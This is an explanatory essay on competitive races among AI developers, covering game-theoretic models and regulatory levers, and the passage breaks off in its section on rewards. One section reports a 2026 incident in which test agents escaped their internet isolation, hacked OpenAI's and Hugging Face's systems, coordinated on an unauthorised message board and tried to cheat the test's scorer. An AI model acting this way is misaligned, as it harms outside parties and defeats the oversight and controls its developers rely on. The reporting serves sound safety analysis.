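# Preventing an unsafe race among AI developers: policy levers and the timing of intervention

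## How competition can push AI developers into unsafe practice

An AI race is a competition in which reaching a capability or market first brings a much larger reward than reaching it later. The phrase is used for both the commercial rivalry between frontier developers and the political rivalry, mainly between the United States and China. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In both rivalries, observers worry that each competitor will skip safety work that all of them would prefer everyone to do. Researchers, officials and the companies have proposed many ways to prevent this, but they disagree about which to use and when a government should step in.

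Unsafe development means skipping precautions to save time or money when building or releasing AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, describes these precautions: testing systems during development, studying their likely social effects before release, delaying release until there is evidence that a system is safe, and abandoning projects that cannot meet that standard. They take money and, more importantly in a race, time. The first company to reach the market may secure patents or trade secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers.

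Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this prize is an assumption. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes in the market, and some business researchers think they often come out ahead. Where they do, speed is worth less and competition puts less pressure on safety. But even if the race has no finish line, companies that expect to spend years trying to stay in front have much the same reason to hurry, provided that nobody's lead is secure yet.

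### Escalation

Safety cuts can escalate because one developer's shortcut gives its rivals a reason to take one too. Suppose that several companies are building similar models, and one of them moves staff from safety testing to development. This raises its chance of finishing first and lowers everyone else's. A rival can make the same cut to regain its position. The two companies are then roughly where they started relative to each other, but both have riskier products. Askell and colleagues reason that the cuts can go on until even winning is barely worthwhile. A company may also cut safety testing just because it expects a rival to do so, without having seen the rival make any cuts.

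Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not usually neglect safety to do so. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers punish an established industry for its safety failures, which limits how far competition can erode safety. They thought this limit was weaker for AI because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is and because, in 2019, few laws were aimed at AI. Competition can also lead to unsafe practice in a mature industry. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) cites the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner whose limitations Boeing hid, with fatal results, under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

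### Prisoner's dilemmas and coordination problems

Whether a developer gains from a shortcut can depend on what its rival does. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, distinguishes two situations here that call for different remedies. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

A prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

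| | B develops safely | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A develops safely | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts corners | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between developing safely and cutting corners. Each outcome gets a number, higher being better, though only the order of the numbers matters much. If B develops safely, A gets 4 by cutting corners and 3 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each. The numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them for states deciding whether to rush towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans across all cognitive tasks.

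Promises do not help much in this situation, since a developer that believes its rival's promise does best by breaking its own. The payoffs have to change. A fine of more than 2, collected every time a developer cuts corners, would make safe development the better choice whatever its rival does. A fine between 1 and 2 would deter a developer from cutting corners only if its rival develops safely.

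That halfway position is a coordination problem, and it can arise without any fine. Suppose the reward for being the only one to cut corners drops from 4 to 2, perhaps because customers avoid the unsafe product:

| | B develops safely | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A develops safely | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A cuts corners | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each developer would now act safely if it were sure that the other would too. Game theorists call this version a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Giving each developer that assurance can be enough to make both act safely.

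How much assurance depends on the numbers, and Askell and colleagues give the condition. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B developing safely. Let *a* be A's payoff when both are safe, *b* when only A is safe, *c* when only A cuts corners, and *d* when both do. A has reason to develop safely when

*p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d*

With the stag-hunt numbers, the condition becomes 3*p* > 2, so A needs to be more than two-thirds confident in B. With the prisoner's-dilemma numbers, *p* would have to be greater than 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Under this condition, five changes could improve matters: more trust, a better outcome from joint restraint, a smaller loss for whoever is careful alone, a smaller gain for whoever defects alone, and a worse outcome when everybody defects. Askell and colleagues point out that any change to the payoffs and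 probabilities that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for a coordination problem is therefore the more dangerous error, because assurances would leave the incentive to defect in place.

It is not obvious whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem such as the stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), thinks the leading companies see themselves in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others would not take advantage. Taken literally, though, this describes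 a coordination problem, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would do better to keep racing even if it were sure the others would slow down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is more dangerous, and winning less decisive, than advocates of racing suppose. They therefore lower the payoffs in their table from 4 to 3 for racing alone and from 2 to 1 when both race, and conclude that racing no longer dominates. This is true only in a narrow sense. A state certain of its rival's restraint would now be indifferent, but any doubt would still lead it to race, so the revised example is exactly on the border between the two problems. Their fuller case also relies on the claim that one side's restraint makes the other's more likely.

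Competition between AI developers is not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn more in every round than two safe ones, and only the accumulating risk of disaster leaves them worse off over the whole race. Repeated interaction can also help, because real developers can reward restraint and retaliate against shortcuts. According to Askell and colleagues, this may make a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. They add that very rapid progress would weaken this effect, since a race that a single advance could decide is more like a game played only once.

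### Harm to people outside the race

The payoffs discussed so far are the developers' own. External harm falls on people outside the race, so developers leave it out of their calculations. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. AI has many equivalents, such as a biased tool that a court buys to decide who stays in custody before trial, which harms the accused. Very large accidents are harder still to deter because a company cannot lose more than it has, so beyond that point a worse disaster costs it nothing extra.

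Harm to the public is a separate reason to intervene, and it would apply even to a company with no rivals, or to rivals who had fully solved their dilemma. If two developers both gained from cutting corners on safety, neither would want the race stopped, but the public could still lose more than they gained. Some models sort races into zones according to what benefits the developers as a group, so a race that looks harmless in those models may still harm everyone else. Competition can also hurt the competitors while helping others. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it but benefits their customers, so the fact that competitors are making each other worse off does not by itself justify a rule.

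### The available levers

Governments and developers have roughly ten kinds of measure to choose from.

- Fines take away some or all of the gain from unsafe development once a regulator has found it.
- Rewards raise the return on developing safely.
- Enforceable commitments let developers choose to promise certain precautions and attach a penalty to breaking the promise.
- Minimum standards forbid any developer to go below a set level of care.
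- Audits send outsiders to check what a developer is actually doing.
- Liability makes developers compensate the people whom their products injure.
- Disclosure rules require developers to report such things as test results and accidents, so that customers, rivals and officials can respond.
- Limits on pace slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.
- Competition policy settles which agreements between rivals count as lawful cooperation on safety and which as collusion.
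- International agreement extends any of these measures to developers that one government cannot reach.

Fines, rewards and liability change the payoffs, and liability also makes developers pay for some of the harm they cause others. Audits and disclosure mainly affect *p*, each developer's confidence in the others, and the chance that a penalty will be imposed. Schemes often combine the two kinds of measure for that reason. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes of industry self-regulation in the United States, Responsible Care in chemicals and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose sanctions.

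Policy levers can also do damage. Officials who cannot tell how risky a system is may be too strict or too lax. Badly designed rules can discourage innovation or even add to the danger, and AI companies can move to another country fairly easily.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) reports that in July, during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got around the controls that separated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" and expects many other developers' models to become comparably capable soon.

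METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, was written by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, also a non-profit. They found that roughly 1,200 agents (copies of a model working through tasks on their own), which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on an outside company. Their main aim appeared to be to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking online for solutions to the test.

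Hugging Face had no part in the test, so its losses are a clear case of external harm. The incident alone does not show that competition caused them. OpenAI names four patterns of model behaviour that contributed: cheating for reward, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. All four could arise even if a developer had no competitors. OpenAI says it reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do.

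OpenAI also had management lapses. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what it meant, and testing resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Haste to keep up with competitors could explain the failure, but so could poor communication. Distinguishing between these explanations would require evidence about why managers made their decisions. METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, but their remit did not cover the company's own investigation or its planned remedies.

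Martin counts the incident among the reasons the heads of rival companies called in September for slower AI development.

### Does talk of a race describe competition or create it?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of a narrative that presents AI development as a race. Either might encourage developers to cut corners or make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that the narrative partly reflected real changes in strategy, as research groups competed for a small pool of talent and states such as China announced that they meant to lead the world in AI.

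Those who think "race" is the right word point to how much the winner stands to gain. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, but for no other state. In Perry World House's collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already driving developers to cut corners.

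Critics argue that talk of an AI race is itself harmful. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, published the argument that the perception of a race, by prompting everyone to deploy unsafe systems, was a greater danger to each country than falling behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have promoted the idea in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings as an argument against regulating them. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the rivalry with China is not a race, or not one worth running. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that developers are hurrying and say they are racing, but argues this does not mean that speed serves even their own interests.

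The critics seem to have a stronger case about states than about companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that states were not yet racing to AGI, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. They warned that a state which raced anyway could start the race it feared. Commercial pressure does not depend on rhetoric in the same way. Martin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week of the calls to slow down.

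How much harm the talk can do depends on which problem the competitors face. In a pure prisoner's dilemma it changes little, because cutting corners benefits a developer whatever it believes about its rival. In the coordination problem above, a developer that is 70 per cent confident that its rival will stay safe has reason to stay safe too. A speech that lowers its confidence to 60 per cent gives it reason to cut corners, whether or not the speech is true.

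## The case for regulating some races and not others

Safety rules take time and money to follow, and where the danger they remove is small, the burden may outweigh the benefit. Some researchers therefore want governments to regulate only those races in which competition leads developers to a result that is bad for them as a group. The most detailed argument for this view is in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in revised form in 2020. Han and colleagues had no data on real AI races, so they built a mathematical model to work out when developers would cut corners and when this would hurt them.

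### How the model works

Two developers compete to reach an AI capability. A developer that takes every precaution needs *W* rounds to reach it. The first to finish wins a prize, *B*, and if both finish together, they split it. In each round, their intermediate products also earn a total of *b*, which the developers divide in proportion to their speed.

In every round, each developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost *c* per round and slow the work down. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and needs *W* rounds to finish, while an unsafe one moves at speed *s* > 1 and needs only *W*/*s*.

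Skipping precautions carries two risks. The detection probability, *p_fo*, is the chance in each round that customers discover what the developer is doing and refuse its product, so it earns nothing that round. The setback risk, *p_r*, is the chance that a developer that skips precautions in every round loses all its gains, including the prize, to a disaster. Skipping precautions half the time halves this risk, and always taking them eliminates it.

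Han and colleagues give developers three strategies: always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer takes precautions in the first round, then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

The developers do not calculate which strategy is best. They copy others who are doing well, an approach that researchers call evolutionary game theory. In the main examples, 100 developers race one another in pairs, and from time to time one of them compares its average payoff per round with another's. If its own payoff is *f_A* and the other's is *f_B*, it switches to the other's strategy with probability

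*1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))*

where *β* sets how strongly payoffs influence the decision. When the payoffs are equal the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as the other developer's lead grows. Developers also try out a different strategy at random once in a while. From these rules one can calculate how common each strategy becomes in the long run, and competition "selects" a behaviour in this model when imitation makes it common.

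### A short race in numbers

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income earned along the way. The paper's main example has a prize of 10,000 and a length of 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 for each round of safe work, compared with an income of 4. The other parameters are a safety cost of 1, a speed advantage of 1.5 and a detection probability of 0.5.

Suppose the setback risk is 0.6. Two safe developers each get half the prize, or 50 per round, and half the income, or 2. Each pays 1 for precautions and ends up with 51.

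Two unsafe developers finish in about 67 rounds, so half the prize is worth 75 per round to each of them. Each also earns an average of 1.5 per round, which allows for a one-in-four chance that customers reject both products and nobody earns anything. The total is 76.5 per round, but they have only a 40 per cent chance of keeping it, so the expected payoff is 30.6 per round.

An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins the whole prize, worth 150 a round, and earns an average income of 1.2 a round. After allowing for the risk of a setback, its expected payoff is 60.5 a round. The safe rival wins no prize. It earns 4 in rounds when customers catch the unsafe developer and 1.6 in other rounds, and averages 1.8 after subtracting the cost of precautions.

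Set out in the same way as the earlier tables, the payoffs are:

| | Rival develops safely | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51, 51 | 1.8, 60.5 |
| Developer cuts corners | 60.5, 1.8 | 30.6, 30.6 |

If 99 developers are safe and one is unsafe, the unsafe developer's average payoff is 60.5 and the others' is about 50.5. With *β* at 0.1, the value in the paper's main example, a safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one has a 73 per cent chance of copying it. When half the developers are unsafe, their average payoff has fallen to about 46, but that of the safe developers has fallen to 26, so unsafe development keeps spreading. Once all the developers are unsafe, each gets 30.6, down from 51 at the start.

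The threat of retaliation does not deter unsafe development in a short race, although Askell and colleagues argued that repeated dealings may give developers a reason to hold back. A conditionally safe developer reacts only after its unsafe rival has gained half a step in the first round. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival stays ahead and wins the prize.

Detection does not prevent unsafe development either. Even if customers caught the unsafe developer in every round, its expected payoff against a safe rival would be 60, compared with 51 for being safe, because it would lose its income but could still win the prize. A regulator that could withhold the prize would therefore have much more influence over developers than one that could only reduce their sales during the race.

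### Where the boundaries come from

Whether a short race needs regulating depends on which behaviour is better for the developers as a group and which behaviour competition selects. Both can be calculated without income and safety costs, because these are so small compared with the prize.

Two safe developers each get *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe ones get *s* times as much, provided that they avoid a setback. Safety is therefore better for the group when

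*B/2W > (1 − p_r) · sB/2W*, which simplifies to *p_r > 1 − 1/s*

To find out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues ask which does better against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Game theorists call the better one risk-dominant, and in a large population it is the one more likely to take over. A safe developer gets half the prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, making three halves in all, which it collects faster but may lose. Competition selects safety when

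*B/2W > (1 − p_r) · 3sB/2W*, which simplifies to *p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)*

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. The compliance zone lies above 0.78, where safety is best for the developers as a group and competition favors it. The dilemma zone lies between 0.33 and 0.78, where safety is still best for the group but competition favors cutting corners. The innovation zone lies below 0.33, where cutting corners is better for the group and competition favors it.

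In this model, only the dilemma zone has a problem for regulation to correct. In the compliance zone, regulation would make little difference because developers tend towards safety anyway. In the innovation zone it would do harm, which is what over-regulation means here. At a setback risk of 0.1, for example, two unsafe developers each expect a payoff of 68.9, and a rule that made them both safe would reduce it by about a quarter.

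The boundaries move with the speed advantage:

| Speed advantage | Dilemma zone begins at | Dilemma zone ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The dilemma zone is widest when cutting corners saves very little time, because even a tiny lead wins the entire prize, while the group gains almost nothing from finishing slightly sooner.

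The paper concludes that controlling developers' speed appears essential in a short race. The table suggests that partial control could backfire. At a setback risk of 0.4, reducing the speed advantage from 2 to 1.5 would move a race from the innovation zone into the dilemma zone. Developers would still cut corners, but would no longer save enough time to make up for the danger.

### Two problems inside the dilemma zone

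The dilemma zone contains both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination problem. Han and colleagues do not separate them, but the boundary can be calculated from their payoffs. At a setback risk of 0.6, cutting corners gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. The race becomes a coordination problem when a developer with a safe rival does better by being safe too. In the worked example, this happens when 51 is more than 151.2 × (1 − *p_r*), so the setback risk *p_r* must be above about 0.66.

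At 0.7, for instance, a developer that cuts corners against a safe rival gets 45.4, less than the 51 it would get if both were safe. But if its rival is unsafe, it gets 1.8 by being safe and about 23 by cutting corners too. It therefore has to be about 79 per cent confident that its rival will be safe before safety is the better choice. The confidence required falls to about one half at the top of the dilemma zone.

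A regulator would need different tools for the two parts. Between 0.66 and 0.78, audits or disclosure might be enough, since they could assure each developer that its rival is acting safely. Between 0.33 and 0.66, the payoffs have to change. At 0.6, a developer gains 9.5 per round by cutting corners against a safe rival and 28.8 by doing so against an unsafe one. An expected penalty of 10 per round would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, but a penalty of about 29 would be needed to make safety the better choice whatever the rival does.

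Developers in the compliance zone could also get stuck in unsafe behaviour. At a setback risk of 0.8, a developer that is sure its rival will cut corners has an expected payoff of 15.3 from doing the same and only 1.8 from being safe. Developers that imitate one another tend to move towards safety at this level of risk, but an industry that started out cutting corners might take a long time to stop. The paper allows that encouragement may be useful in the compliance and innovation zones while developers are still unsure which behaviour has the higher payoff.

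### More than two developers

Extra competitors make the dilemma zone larger. With *N* developers in the race, the lower boundary stays at 1 − 1/*s*, but the upper one rises to

*1 − 1/(N · H_N · s)*, where *H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N*

For two developers, *N* · *H_N* is 3, which gives the earlier formula. For five developers with a speed advantage of 1.5, the upper boundary is 0.94 and the compliance zone nearly disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that cuts corners on safety and wins.

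The prisoner's dilemma also covers more of the parameter space with five developers than with two. A lone unsafe developer among five wins the whole prize instead of a fifth of it, so cutting corners remains the better choice until the setback risk passes 1 − 1/(*Ns*), or about 0.87. Assurance alone could work only when the risk is between 0.87 and 0.94. If the model is roughly right about frontier AI, where several companies compete, promises of restraint are less likely to be enough than the two-developer version suggests.

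These results assume that every developer is equally likely to face every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption and placed developers on networks where each competed only with its neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, almost nothing changed. On networks where a few developers had many rivals and most had only a few, unsafe development became much less common in both short and long races. The paper suggests that a regulator could influence a whole industry by concentrating on the developers with the most rivals.

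That is useful for a large and uneven industry, such as the many firms that build products on top of AI models. It is less helpful for the frontier, where a handful of companies all compete directly with one another. This is closer to the original model than to the simulations, which used populations of between 100 and about 1,000 developers.

### Long races

In a long race, the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more. The paper's example keeps the prize at 10,000 but extends the race to a million rounds, so the prize is worth only a hundredth of a unit per round. Developers then gain little from finishing first and depend mainly on customers buying their product, so detection replaces speed as the main influence on their behaviour.

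With a detection probability of 0.5 and a setback risk of 0.2, and ignoring the tiny contribution of the prize, the payoffs are:

| | Rival develops safely | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.80, 0.96 |
| Developer cuts corners | 0.96, 1.80 | 1.20, 1.20 |

Each developer now earns more by being safe, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both cut corners. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which caution is the selfish choice. Each would save 1 per round by dropping its precautions, and their combined income would fall only if both were caught at once, because when only one is caught, the other takes the whole market.

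For this reason, Han and colleagues argue that regulators of long races should sometimes encourage risk-taking. Safety is better for the developers as a group only when

*p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − p_fo²))*

With an income of 4 and a safety cost of 1, this boundary is 0.5 if customers never detect unsafe work and 0.33 if they detect it half the time. If they detect it more than about 71 per cent of the time, safety is best at any setback risk. But when the setback risk is low to moderate, the developers' average payoff falls as detection improves. When the risk is high, their average payoff is greatest at a moderate level of detection.

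The penalty for being caught can last more than one round. If customers shun an offender for much of the remaining race, the results in a long race are the same as if detection were certain. In a short race the results do not change, because the offender still collects the prize.

Part of the argument for risk-taking depends on a questionable payoff formula. When detection is weak, developers in the model are too cautious mainly because the conditionally safe strategy does well. A developer using this strategy against an unsafe rival skips precautions in almost every round, yet the formula gives it no setback risk. If the formula included the risk implied by the paper's own rule, the strategy would outcompete the always unsafe strategy only at risk levels where safety was better for the group anyway, so it would no longer make developers too cautious. The example in the table avoids this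 problem because the always safe strategy is enough to make caution spread there.

Adding competitors strengthens the case for risk-taking in long races, but most of the benefit is the money saved on precautions and has little to do with innovation. The income is fixed, so five developers divide the same amount as two, while each still pays the full cost of precautions. With an income of 6 and no detection, the group does better by cutting corners when the risk is below 0.33 with two developers, and below 0.83 with five.

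### The advice to regulators

The paper advises regulators to estimate roughly how long a race will last before deciding what to do. They need to know only whether the end is near or far, not the exact date. In a short race, they should then estimate the setback risk and the speed advantage, and restrain developers if those values fall in the dilemma zone. In a long race, they should pay more attention to how closely developers are monitored. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, warns that regulating every race regardless of risk and timing may not have the intended effect.

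Members of the team gave a simpler account in The Conversation, where they called short races "AI sprints" and long ones "AI marathons". They noted that there are hundreds of AI races, from digital marketing to military hardware, and argued against one rule for all of them. In their view, the sprints due to end soonest are the most important to regulate, while regulating marathons is less urgent and could prevent them from reaching their potential.

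The simple version is easier to remember but leaves out half of the test. Under the original model, a sprint with a setback risk of 0.2 and a speed advantage of 1.5 should not be regulated, while under the popular version it would be a priority for regulation. The article's claim that careless competitors always won the quick races is true only in the sense that they always finish ahead of careful ones, because the model makes them faster. Above a setback risk of 0.78, disasters harm them so much that other developers stop copying them.

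According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar link between risk and racing in a different model, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms could race perpetually when the risk was low, but not when it was high. This supports the idea that the level of danger affects how developers behave, but it does not establish that governments should leave low-risk races alone. Whether they should depends on whose losses count and how valuable faster development is.

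### Harm to people outside the race

Han and colleagues define "social welfare" as the developers' average payoff, so it excludes harm to anyone else. They also test a version that still counts only harm to competitors, but in which a disaster takes some or all of the safe rival's earnings too. They find little difference in short races, which is unsurprising because a safe developer that has lost the race has only 1.8 per round to lose.

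*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 online experiment based on this kind of race, also tested only private risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead calculates the effect of the shared danger separately from the effect of competing to be first.

Outsiders can be added to the model of Han and colleagues with one extra term. Let *d* be the external harm caused by one unsafe developer's disaster, measured in multiples of what a safe developer earns. Count a safe developer's payoff as 1. An unsafe developer then produces *s* if all goes well and a loss of *d* to other people if it does not. Safety is better for developers and outsiders together when

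*1 > (1 − p_r) · s − p_r · d*, which simplifies to *p_r > (s − 1)/(s + d)*

If *d* is zero, this is the same as the original boundary, which is 0.33 for a speed advantage of 1.5. If *d* is 3.5, the boundary falls to 0.10. In the worked example, a *d* of 3.5 corresponds to harm of about 11,900 over the whole race, not much more than the prize of 10,000. The upper boundary stays at 0.78 because developers still ignore the harm when choosing what to do. The range in which competition gives the wrong result therefore grows from 0.33–0.78 to 0.10–0.78.

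Outsiders can also benefit from AI, for example through better cancer diagnosis, and delay would deprive them of some of that benefit. If they gain as much from a successful race as the developers do, and lose that gain in a disaster, the threshold would be about 0.15 with the same harm as before. This somewhat strengthens the case for leaving low-risk races alone, but does not restore the original boundary.

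If the harm were a hundred times larger, the threshold would be about 0.3 per cent even with those benefits included. The innovation zone would then be too small to be of much use, because nobody could show that a new system's risk was that low. The case for selective regulation is therefore strongest for products whose failures mostly hurt their makers, and weakest for the most capable systems, whose failures could hurt a great many people.

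External harm also changes the advice on long races. In the example with a setback risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers each got 1.20 and two safe ones each got 1.00. This advantage of 0.20 disappears if a disaster harms outsiders by more than 1.00, the payoff of a single safe developer. Caution is then right for society, even though it looked excessive from the developers' point of view.

### The value of finishing sooner

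Even without external harm, the innovation zone depends on how one counts the benefits of speed. The model uses average payoffs per round, but an unsafe race has fewer rounds. In the worked example, two safe developers each earn 51 per round for 100 rounds, a total of 5,100. Two unsafe developers that avoid a setback each earn 76.5 per round for about 67 rounds, which is also 5,100.

Cutting corners therefore earns the group the same money sooner, with a chance of losing it all. If the measure were total earnings, safety would be better for the developers in a short race at any setback risk above zero, and there would be no innovation zone.

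Averaging per round makes sense if developers can move straight on to another race of equal value, since those who finish early can then win more prizes. It also makes sense if society benefits proportionally from getting the technology sooner. It makes less sense for a prize that can be won only once, such as a lasting lead in general-purpose AI. Winning that lead in 67 rounds instead of 100 might make it worth more, but probably not 50% more.

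### Assumptions about the competitors

In the model, developers can gain speed only by skipping precautions. Real companies can also move faster by hiring better researchers, buying more computing power or having better ideas, so a careful company may still win. The model's two developers also start level and have the same abilities. A company with a large lead might be able to take precautions that would make a close competitor lose the race.

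The model also gives safe developers no risk of disaster, which makes precautions look more effective than they are. If careful work still failed one time in ten, the lower boundary for a speed advantage of 1.5 would rise from 0.33 to 0.40 and the upper one from 0.78 to 0.80. This would slightly strengthen the case against regulation, unlike external harm, which weakens it.

Assuming that the winner takes the whole prize has a larger effect. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races when advanced AI may support several solutions side by side. If the winner took three-quarters of the prize and the runner-up the rest, the upper boundary would fall from 0.78 to 0.60, so more races would be safe without regulation. The paper also objects that the models ignore the social setting, including how users' expectations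 and official scrutiny influence what companies disclose and how they design their systems.

Han and colleagues also note that their model treats the length of a race as fixed, although exposure of unsafe work might damage public trust and make the race longer. They add that the model treats a distant goal such as AGI as the finish line of a single race, although reaching it will probably require solving several smaller problems, each with its own timescale. A frontier developer might then be in a short race to release its next model and a long race towards AGI at the same time. The advice drawn from the model differs for the two races, but the same staff would be doing the safety work for both.

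## The case for penalties tied to voluntary safety commitments

To restrain only the races in the dilemma zone, a regulator has to know how dangerous a technology is and how much time developers save by skipping precautions. Nobody has good data on either while the technology is new. The research group that argued for selective regulation therefore looked for an incentive that would make developers safer when safety is best for them as a group, without slowing them down when it is not. After trying sanctions and rewards, the group proposed letting developers choose whether to make a binding safety promise and penalizing only those who break one.

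### Sanctions between competitors

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds sanctions and rewards to the short race from the previous section. Both change a developer's speed, which decides who wins the prize. In this version, the competitors apply them to each other. A safe developer might slow an unsafe rival by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it. The safe developer might help a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff.

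A sanctioning developer always takes precautions. Once it sees its rival skip them, it reduces the rival's speed by *s_β* from the next round on, which also reduces its own speed by *s_α*. As before, a safe developer moves at speed 1, and an unsafe one moves at 1.5 in the main example.

Suppose that the sanction costs each side 1.5. Both developers then stop, and nobody ever wins the prize. With a setback risk of 0.6, the payoffs per round are as follows. (They differ slightly from the earlier figures because the model now leaves out detection by customers.)

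| | Rival is safe and sanctions | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe and sanctions | 51, 51 | −1, 0 |
| Developer cuts corners | 0, −1 | 30.8, 30.8 |

Without the sanction, an unsafe developer would get a payoff of 61 against a safe rival, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The sanction turns it into a coordination problem, in which safety becomes the better choice once a developer is about 38 per cent confident that its rival is a sanctioner.

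Weaker sanctions do less. If the sanction costs both sides the same but leaves the unsafe developer moving, that developer still wins, after *r* = (*W* − *s_α*)/(*s* − *s_α*) rounds. Competition favours sanctioners over unsafe developers when

*p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)*

For a race of 100 rounds, this gives:

| Speed each side loses | Sanctioners do better above a setback risk of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
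| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 |

A sanction can help even if it hurts the sanctioner as much as the offender. Han and colleagues point out that this is unusual, since punishment in most social dilemmas promotes cooperation only when it does the punisher little harm. The improvement may not last, because when everyone is safe, developers that never sanction anyone earn as much as sanctioners do and can gradually replace them. Unsafe developers can then exploit the lack of enforcement until sanctioners spread again.

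Sanctions that slow the rival much more than the sanctioner create the opposite problem. Suppose that a sanction reduces the rival's speed by 1 and the sanctioner's by 0.3. The unsafe rival drops to 0.5 and the sanctioner to 0.7, so the sanctioner overtakes it and wins. This is useful in the dilemma zone, but it works just as well at a setback risk of 0.1, where two unsafe developers would expect payoffs of 69.3 each and two safe ones get 51. Safety still spreads and leaves the developers worse off, which is the over-regulation that the group wanted to avoid.

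The model also excludes the danger of false accusations, because its sanctioners act only on real offences. In this example, a sanctioner earns about 72 per round against an unsafe rival and 51 against a safe one, so a real company in that position would have a motive to accuse a careful rival falsely. The paper does mention that companies could slow their competitors for bad reasons, for instance with cyberattacks.

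### Rewards

A rewarding developer is always safe and adds *s_β* to the speed of a safe rival, at a cost of *s_α* to its own. Competition favours rewarders over unsafe developers when

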